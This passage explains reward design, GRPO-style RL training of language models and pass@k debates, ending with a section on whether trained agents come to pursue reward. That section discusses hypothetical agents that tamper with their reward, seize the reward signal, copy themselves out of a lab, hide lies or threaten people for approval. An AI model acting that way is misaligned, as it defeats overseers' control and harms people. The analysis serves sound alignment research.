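Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. Their analysis does not cover how rewards affect learning, so an agent may still struggle to learn from a reward function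 that expresses the task correctly.

A more general result comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises. A Markov reward can represent someone's preferences between policies if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between gambles. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns how preferences treat time.

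### Learned rewards that confuse reward with value

Designers who can't write a reward rule can train a program to learn one from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program fits a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher total rewards. This assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. Marklund and colleagues argue that people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone comparing two clips of chess will probably prefer the one that ends in a better position, even if neither shows a win. The learned function may then reward reaching that position, although the position is valuable only as a step towards winning.

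Marklund and colleagues prove that this confusion can be complete. If people compare single steps from the same state, and their choices depend on the immediate reward plus the optimal value of the next state, then unlimited data connecting all the states yield a learned reward function equal to the optimal value function plus a constant.

In the row of cells, a reward equal to the optimal value of each cell the agent enters would be 0.9 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 4. Moving between them forever would be worth about 9.5, compared with 1 for leaving. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards the change in value, so moving back cancels the gain from moving forward.

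Even slight confusion can be harmful. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step, if it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a middle state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or continue to a goal with a large reward M. From the goal it returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 in the middle state. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns about 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the middle state and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

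Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where an agent can't often revisit highly rewarding states but can easily stay in, or return to, the states that lead to them. They cite an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

Learning advantages instead of values would avoid the problem in theory. Using the exact optimal advantage function as a reward preserves the best policies, as shaping with Φ = V* does. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned advantages were approximate.

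*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes learning a reward function and a value function together from a person's choices between clips of behavior. Each clip's score is the sum of its rewards plus the person's estimate of the value of its final state. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right will prefer clips in which it moves left if they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. The learned value function can represent that mistaken belief, so the reward function doesn't have to.

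Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method can recover a reward function that matches people's goals even if their beliefs about the environment are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent those goals, and that each person judges every clip using the same beliefs about what would happen next.

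## What changes when the agent is a pretrained language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning. During this training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, the policy is the model's probabilities for that token, and a trajectory is a complete answer. Unless the model uses outside tools, the environment has no randomness, because adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text.

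The reward usually comes only at the end. For a maths problem or a programming task, an automatic checker gives 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

The model explores by sampling each token from its probabilities, and a temperature setting makes the choice more or less random, as in Boltzmann exploration. Pretraining therefore determines most of what the model tries. A policy that chose evenly among 50,000 tokens would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never receive a reward. A pretrained model might solve the same problem in one attempt out of ten.

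These habits also have a drawback, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Answers that depart from them are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training tends to keep the model close to what it already does.

### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

When PPO, an actor-critic method, trains a language model, its critic estimates the value of every partial answer, and generalised advantage estimation turns those values into an advantage for each token. *TPPO* (2026) shows that if the reward is 0 or 1 at the end and there is no discounting, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly.

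*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for omitting the critic. The critic is typically a second network about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Usually only the last token gets a reward, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

The alternative is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is

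Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in answer i gets this same advantage. The update makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. It computes a new estimate for each group instead of learning a value function, and it has no estimates for partial answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

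*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a group size of 64. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### A group of eight

Suppose the model samples eight answers and one is right. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer has −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages add up to 0.

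| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. The paper's analysis implies that reward can't reinforce a solution the model never samples, so a model could in principle influence its own training by what it samples.

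If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%. On average, it would take about 13 groups to get one with a success. A group of 64 has a 47% chance. A larger reward for success wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help the greedy agent that never reached the right exit.

A model can still improve on a question when all its sampled answers are wrong. Training on other questions changes the same weights, so it can raise the success rate on this one. A designer can also drop the group average and give every wrong answer a reward of −1. The update then makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for all other answers, but doesn't indicate which of them is right.

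### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, is 92%. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k is meant to measure how many problems the model can solve at all. To reduce noise, pass@k was estimated by drawing n answers to each problem, counting the number c that were correct, and computing the chance that a random selection of k of the n answers would include a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n −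 c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

One study compared base models with RLVR-trained versions (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) on maths, programming and visual reasoning tasks. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. One of the study's experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO training on difficult maths problems.

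| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the test problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five percentage points. Both can happen because the scores are averages over problems, and training can affect each problem differently. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

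The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because the code must pass every test.

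The fall in pass@256 is less uniform than the headline result suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the difficult test problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on an easier set. The clearest losses came with longer training.

Pass@k also can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 1.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model normally gives every possible finite answer some probability, however small. Strictly speaking, then, no correct answer is ever new to the model, but researchers can instead measure whether it succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

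### Longer training

Another group replied in 2025 with ProRL, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an extended period. To keep the model exploring, ProRL penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy and periodically updates that copy. The paper argues that the pattern in the pass@k curves appears mainly where the base model is already strong from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can add substantial abilities elsewhere.

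Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models against their base model on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside maths, which gives some support to the ProRL developers' explanation. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts shown.

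On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered correctly on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every question. Training therefore added nothing here by the pass@k standard, but it made a user who wants one correct answer much more likely to get it on the first attempt. On a task that involved counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

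### Why pass@256 can fall while some abilities grow

A lower pass@256 overall doesn't rule out new abilities, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training causes the losses by focusing mostly on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which gives a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. This slightly overstates the case for problems the model rarely solves, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% sometimes yields one correct answer in eight, and its pass@256 is 92%.

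In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. By the end, it solved 64% of the training problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Chance would produce some of these cases, so a second experiment is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, with a reward of −1 for each answer, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. Updates on problems that the model already often solved tended to lower pass@256.

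Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each problem by how much a higher success rate on it is expected to raise pass@k, and skips problems where the expected gain is small. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while ordinary REINFORCE lowered it to 68.7%. Its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% against 39.6%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

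*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Its own method's advantage came mostly from not losing those problems. The evidence covers one family of models and two maths tests.

### When the model never finds a complete solution

Cai and colleagues give the student model a little help with problems it can't solve. They first sample 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of the model's abilities. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the student model learns from them before GRPO begins. They repeat the whole cycle three times.

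Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, training with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Like the stored walk to the right exit in the row of cells, the teacher's solutions make a reward reachable, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have found the new solutions by themselves.

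A model can also learn to solve problems it almost never solved before just by getting more reliable at familiar steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. If a solution needs 40 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, its chance of completing the solution is 0.7⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.6 million. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

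Controlled experiments support this when the model has already learned the steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to train models to recall facts stored in their weights and to use new facts from the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught models to combine the two skills only if they had first mastered each one separately. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning didn't improve pass@128 on problems needing 2 to 10 operations, the range covered in pretraining. It did improve pass@128 on longer problems when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range.

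A language model that can perform every step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some could carry out every operation reliably but didn't improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. With a modest number of worked examples of the combinations, they could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

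Qu reconciles the opposing results by measuring how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately. If both are high, training mainly increases reliability. If the model can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution, training can produce new combinations of steps, provided that some attempts succeed. If it can't perform the steps, it needs other training first. This account fits the results better than either general claim, though Qu's own tests are small and artificial.

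*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the more sceptical view. It finds that training improved models' behaviour by changing their final output probabilities, while their internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed largely the same. This evidence covers only arithmetic, and a model might still learn to combine steps without changing how it represents errors in each one.

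### Agents that use tools

A model that can search for information has another way to reach new solutions, because what it finds can change what it does next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which the agent can search for only after finding the director's name. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 problems and gave it up to five searches per attempt.

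With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base agent 77. The trained agent solved five that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. On a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the base agent, 33.5% against 36.3%, so it did better only with more attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found in maths.

The sample is too small to establish the difference. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same 200 problems solved only 73 questions. It and the agent trained by reinforcement learning differed on ten questions, and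 the agent solved nine of them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse in maths, where fine-tuning on a large set of problems preserved or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The kind of demonstration probably matters. Zhai and colleagues built their demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, and in 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base agent and 46 for the agent trained with GRPO.

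Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities to the pretrained model, but they also say it works by reweighting strategies the model already has. Both can be true if an ability means success within a fixed number of attempts.

### Loss of variety

Training on sampled answers tends to reduce their variety. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a problem and uses one in 10% of its answers and the other in 1%. Training then reinforces the first method ten times as often on average. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the second may become rarer even though it is always right. The model may then no longer solve other problems that require the second method.

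Researchers usually track this with the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the available tokens:

H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.056. When training drives the entropy towards 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then collects less varied data, so it has less chance of finding better answers. In a training log published in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

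An entropy bonus in the training objective is the obvious remedy for entropy collapse, though it is hard to apply to a language model because the vocabulary is huge and at most points nearly every token would be nonsense. *PAEC* (2026) explains that a uniform bonus can shift probability to those tokens, so it applies the bonus selectively at positions that are more likely to affect the direction of the reasoning. The size of the bonus is also difficult to set. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that a fixed weight on entropy isn't enough to prevent collapse.

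Other remedies change the update. PPO and GRPO limit how much they change a token's probability in one round of updates, typically by ignoring further benefit once the probability has moved by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. ProRL sets the upper and lower limits separately, so rare tokens can be allowed to rise further. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists this limit among the main influences on entropy, along with the variety of training data and the number of updates made on old samples.

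*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) separates the token updates that raise entropy from those that lower it. It attributes entropy collapse to an imbalance between the two and corrects that imbalance during training. In the paper's tests on two base models and six maths benchmarks, this approach gave the best results of the methods compared.

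A designer can also stop training earlier. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one science and maths test from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%. Pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 36.0%, still well above the base model's 24.4%.

Low entropy explains only part of the losses in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Wu and colleagues found that in some trained models, tokens became less predictable on average while final answers became more alike. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same conclusion, so token entropy alone can miss a loss of variety in its answers.

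### Credit within an answer

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, the detour gets the same advantage of 2.65 as the steps that solved the problem. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, all ten get −0.38. As with eligibility traces, these errors tend to average out, but only over many varied samples.

A perfect critic would do better, because the value of the partial answer would drop at the mistake. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that learned critics are often inaccurate in practice and give biased values, so it replaces the critic with more sampling. Since the state is text, the model can continue from any partial answer several times, and the proportion of correct endings estimates the value of that partial answer.

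Suppose six of eight continuations succeed when sampled from just before a step, but only two of eight succeed when sampled from just after it. The step's estimated advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, even if the original answer recovered and ended correctly. With so few continuations, the standard error of that difference is about 0.22, so smaller mistakes could easily go undetected. Estimating the value after each of 20 steps would also take 160 continuations for a single answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that the computation required grows as answers get longer.

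That paper is about improving the critic instead. It examines value flattening, in which a critic's estimates change too little within an answer. If a critic gave the same value, v, to every partial answer, every TD error would be 0 except the last, which would be r − v. With λ = 1, every token would then have an advantage of r − v, so the critic would be no more informative than a group average. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps from the end would have an advantage of less than 1% of r − v, whether or not it mattered.

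*TPPO* also tries to make critics follow these changes in value. It checks their estimates against continuations sampled at selected points, so it can miss changes between those points. Its experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters and final rewards of 0 or 1.

Another approach is to reward the steps directly. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step. The method normalises the scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If an answer's three steps have normalised scores of 1, −1 and 0.5, their tokens get advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

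Such scores give earlier feedback, but they don't directly estimate the chance that the model will finish correctly. As with other shaping rewards, the model may also benefit from adding steps that look good but don't help solve the problem, because each extra step with an above-average score raises the total for every earlier step.

Credit is harder to assign when an agent works through many turns with tools. Sampling continuations from the middle of a task requires restoring the whole environment, including any files the agent has changed, not just the text. The hindsight methods from 2026 described earlier avoid some of this difficulty.

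Training can change some parts of an agent's behaviour more than others, even when every token gets equal credit. Zhai and colleagues trained their agent with one reward per attempt, then measured how well the base model predicted the text of the trained agent's successful attempts. It predicted the searches better than the reasoning about the results, and they concluded that training had mainly changed the reasoning. But reasoning may be harder to predict than a short search query even without training, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included the base model's own attempts.

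## Does a trained agent come to pursue reward itself?

A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes an agent so that it collects more reward, but the trained agent may not aim at reward itself. The common description of an agent as trying to maximise reward may therefore fit the training algorithm better than the trained agent.

Suppose the agent in the row of four cells has learned to walk to the right exit, and the designer stops all learning and disconnects the reward. The agent still walks right because its table holds a high estimate for each move right. If the designer adds a button in cell 1 that raises the reward counter by 1 at every press, the agent ignores it because its estimate for pressing is 0. This agent collected plenty of reward in training, but it does not pursue reward itself.

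A more sophisticated agent might understand how its reward is computed and make plans to increase it. It would behave well only as long as doing so increased its reward, and it might tamper with the reward if it got the chance. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce an agent like this.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that trained agents generally won't have reward as their main aim. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

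The argument starts from the fact that in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE or PPO, reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and the position of its own arm, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it. The update doesn't automatically create thoughts about the button. If the room has blue walls, they are also present whenever the robot succeeds, but few people would expect it to end up pursuing blue walls.

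The convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every action. Turner illustrates this with a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that knew the whole environment would carry the drug's high value back through every state in between, and the optimal policy would be to travel there and take it. An agent that never tries the drug never learns that value, just as the greedy agent never learned about the right exit. The same applies to seizing the reward button. A real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself, so Turner doesn't expect capable agents to explore that way.

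The robot might also avoid the button deliberately. By the time it can foresee what pressing the button would do, it may already have aims of its own, such as clearing rubbish. It can then predict that pressing the button would train it to press again and leave more rubbish on the floor, which is a bad plan given its current aims. A less capable robot might press the button by accident and become more likely to press it again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

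He allowed that agents might care about reward a little, as some people seem to, but he expected it to be a secondary aim.

### What pretraining changes

Turner has since narrowed the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He also no longer describes reward as only strengthening what a network already does, because training can create new abilities.

The largest revision concerns language models, which are pretrained on text about rewards, graders and cheating. A model may therefore already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen them. Turner had reasoned that pursuing reward could become an agent's main aim only if training reinforced it early, and that an agent wouldn't have learned about reward by then. In 2025 he acknowledged that he hadn't understood this point about language models three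 years earlier.

A very small value function shows why it matters. Suppose the robot estimates the value of a plan as

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the plan puts rubbish in the bin, and x₂ is 1 if the robot predicts that the plan will bring a reward. Otherwise they are 0. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the reward of 1 ends the episode. The semi-gradient rule changes each weight by 0.5 times the TD error times its own x.

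A robot with no concept of reward always has x₂ = 0, so w₂ never changes and w₁ approaches 1. It comes to value a full bin without a reward at 1 and a reward without a full bin at 0. A robot that has the concept ends its first successful episode with both weights at 0.5. Its estimate is then exactly right, so learning stops, and it values the two outcomes equally. Both robots received the same reward for the same behaviour. Updates in a real network depend on what it already represents in much the same way, although it doesn't have one labelled weight per concept.

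Turner gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he thought in 2022. Pretraining text is full of stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may do the same. Language models also follow instructions so well that a developer could probably make a reward optimiser on purpose.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, a system given a clear choice would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time. This preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that favour reward. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.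 Finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, wouldn't count.

The last condition is hard to meet. A model that always gave its grader what the grader preferred, regardless of what the user asked for, could meet the other two conditions without refuting Turner's prediction.

### Byrnes on plans and learned values

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) considers a future actor-critic agent that plans using a model of the world. He believes the human brain works roughly this way. The agent imagines a plan, predicts the results and judges them with its learned value function. It gets a signal from the reward function only after it has carried out the plan.

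TD learning moves the value function towards the rewards the agent receives, so its estimates tend to be accurate for familiar plans. Its estimates can be wrong for new plans, which a capable planner keeps inventing. Usually, the reward that follows a plan corrects the error for next time. But if the agent's plan is to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent that.

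Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people refuse to try because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce a large reward, but the learned value function assigns a low value to the plan, and the value function determines what the person does. Some people even change their own rewards to match their values. A person with an alcohol addiction may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. This seems admirable in people, but if an agent changed its reward function in the same way, its designer would find it much harder to predict what the agent would end up trying to do.

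The drug example is inconclusive because addiction also brings illness, pain and loneliness. If these outweigh the pleasure, refusing the drug gives the higher return, and the value function correctly assigns refusal the higher value. Taking the drug would have to give the higher return overall for the example to show that learned values can lead an agent to give up long-run reward, and not just the next reward.

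Byrnes accepts that most algorithms produce a reward maximiser under conditions like those of the convergence theorems. Outside those conditions, he thinks the trained agent may or may not care about the reward function, or even be aware of it.

Byrnes sees a danger both in updating the agent's values for too long and in stopping too early. Values that fit the reward too closely also fit its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent may learn that threatening people's families is a good way to get approval. In the extreme case, the agent seizes control of the reward signal. A designer could stop updating the values earlier, but the values would then depend on which experiences came first and might generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes thinks stopping all value learning at a fixed time is too crude, and he doesn't have a full solution.

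His example of fitting too closely is a reward function that gives a penalty whenever a big spider is in view. At first, the agent also assigns a low value to having a spider nearby but out of sight, because the two situations are similar. But the agent gets no penalty while the spider is out of sight. With a step size of 0.5 and no other rewards, an estimate of −1 for the hidden spider shrinks to −0.5, then −0.25, and so on towards 0, so the agent learns that it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

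Byrnes expects the same to happen with lying. A reward function based only on behaviour penalises only the lies that someone catches, so he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He suggests that people escape this partly because the brain pauses some of its learning. In his hypothesis, the brain learns compassion when other people are present and doesn't unlearn it when they are absent, which would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends. Nobody has yet built an agent of the kind he describes.

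### Planners that use the reward directly

The obvious objection is that many planning programs do calculate reward. They typically score a plan of n steps by adding up the predicted rewards and then using the value function for the state at the end:

score = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV(ŝₙ)

The hats mark predictions by the agent's model.

Suppose the greedy agent that has only ever left by the left exit now has an accurate model of the row of cells, including both rewards. Its value estimates for cells 2, 3 and 4 are still 0. If it looks three moves ahead, it values moving right three times at 0.9³ × 0 = 0, so it leaves on the left for 0.1. If it looks four moves ahead, it finds the reward of 1, values the plan at 0.729 and goes right, although it has never been there. The longer search lets this agent pursue the reward itself instead of relying on its learned values.

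Turner accepts that some planners would pursue reward, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He doesn't expect the same of a program that searches ahead and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. He suggests that the key factor is how much of the computation is search done while choosing an action. The two searches above fit that suggestion if the model predicts the rewards correctly.

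Turner and a critic disagreed over an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and could now enter a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner argued that an agent able to foresee its own training might stay out of the maze, because eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries. The critic replied that an agent able to predict such a large update could also predict the large reward, and that EfficientZero, a planning agent that learns a model of its environment, would get the blueberry. Another participant defended Turner's view, arguing that a value function trained on raspberries would still steer the agent.

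Both sides could be right about different agents. In the formula above, the predicted 100 counts directly toward the plan's score if the search reaches it. An agent that knows about the 100 but scores plans only by its learned values doesn't count it, and may leave the blueberry alone.

A related objection is that a network trained without any planning code might learn to plan internally, because planning earns more reward. It would then need a standard for comparing plans, and predicted reward seems like the one that would earn the most. The reply is that training has to produce this standard too, and in the robot's training, choosing plans by how much rubbish ended up in the bin would have earned exactly as much as choosing them by predicted reward. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that developers don't know how to make a learned planner pursue the reward function they specify, and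 some of Turner's critics thought that work already contained his main point.

### Selection for high reward

Perhaps the most serious objection is that training favours whatever earns more reward, and reward almost never matches the task exactly. For example, when people rate a model's answers, the model can nearly always get a slightly higher rating by considering what the rater will like. An agent that thinks about reward should then earn more of it than one that thinks only about the task, so training should gradually favour the first agent.

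The robot with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose the robot can predict faults in the sensor that detects rubbish. In one episode it gets a reward with the bin empty, and in another it fills the bin and gets no reward.

| Experience of a robot with a concept of reward | Value of a full bin without reward (w₁) | Value of reward without a full bin (w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| One normal episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
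| Then one episode with each fault | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Then one more with each fault | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Normal episodes between faults don't change the two weights, because they still add up to 1. Only the faults distinguish the two aims, and every fault shifts weight towards reward. If the robot couldn't predict the faults, they would add noise to its targets and would not favour either aim in this way.

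Turner replied that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes reach later generations, yet few people make that their goal. The critic answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that more selection would make it stronger. He also thought Turner's reply worked only if reward and task completion agreed almost perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition.

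An agent's choice of what to explore may keep it from learning to pursue reward itself. A capable agent that already cares about the task may avoid situations where the reward doesn't match the task, as people avoid addictive drugs. Its data then never includes the reward's faults, and in the example the weights stay at 0.5. But the agent would need to understand its training and have some control over its experience. A language model doesn't choose which problems its developer gives it, although it does influence which answers it samples.

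The critic also asked how GPT-3, an early large language model, came to represent the meanings of words if training can only strengthen thoughts the network already has. Turner replied that training builds the representations that help a network choose well. A network that has to get out of a maze must distinguish walls from exits, but it gains nothing from also representing a reward counter that always agrees with reaching the exit. This answer is convincing as long as the two agree. When the reward has errors that the agent can foresee, training pushes the agent somewhat towards pursuing reward, and theory alone doesn't settle how strongly it will do so after a finite amount of training.

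### The comparison with people

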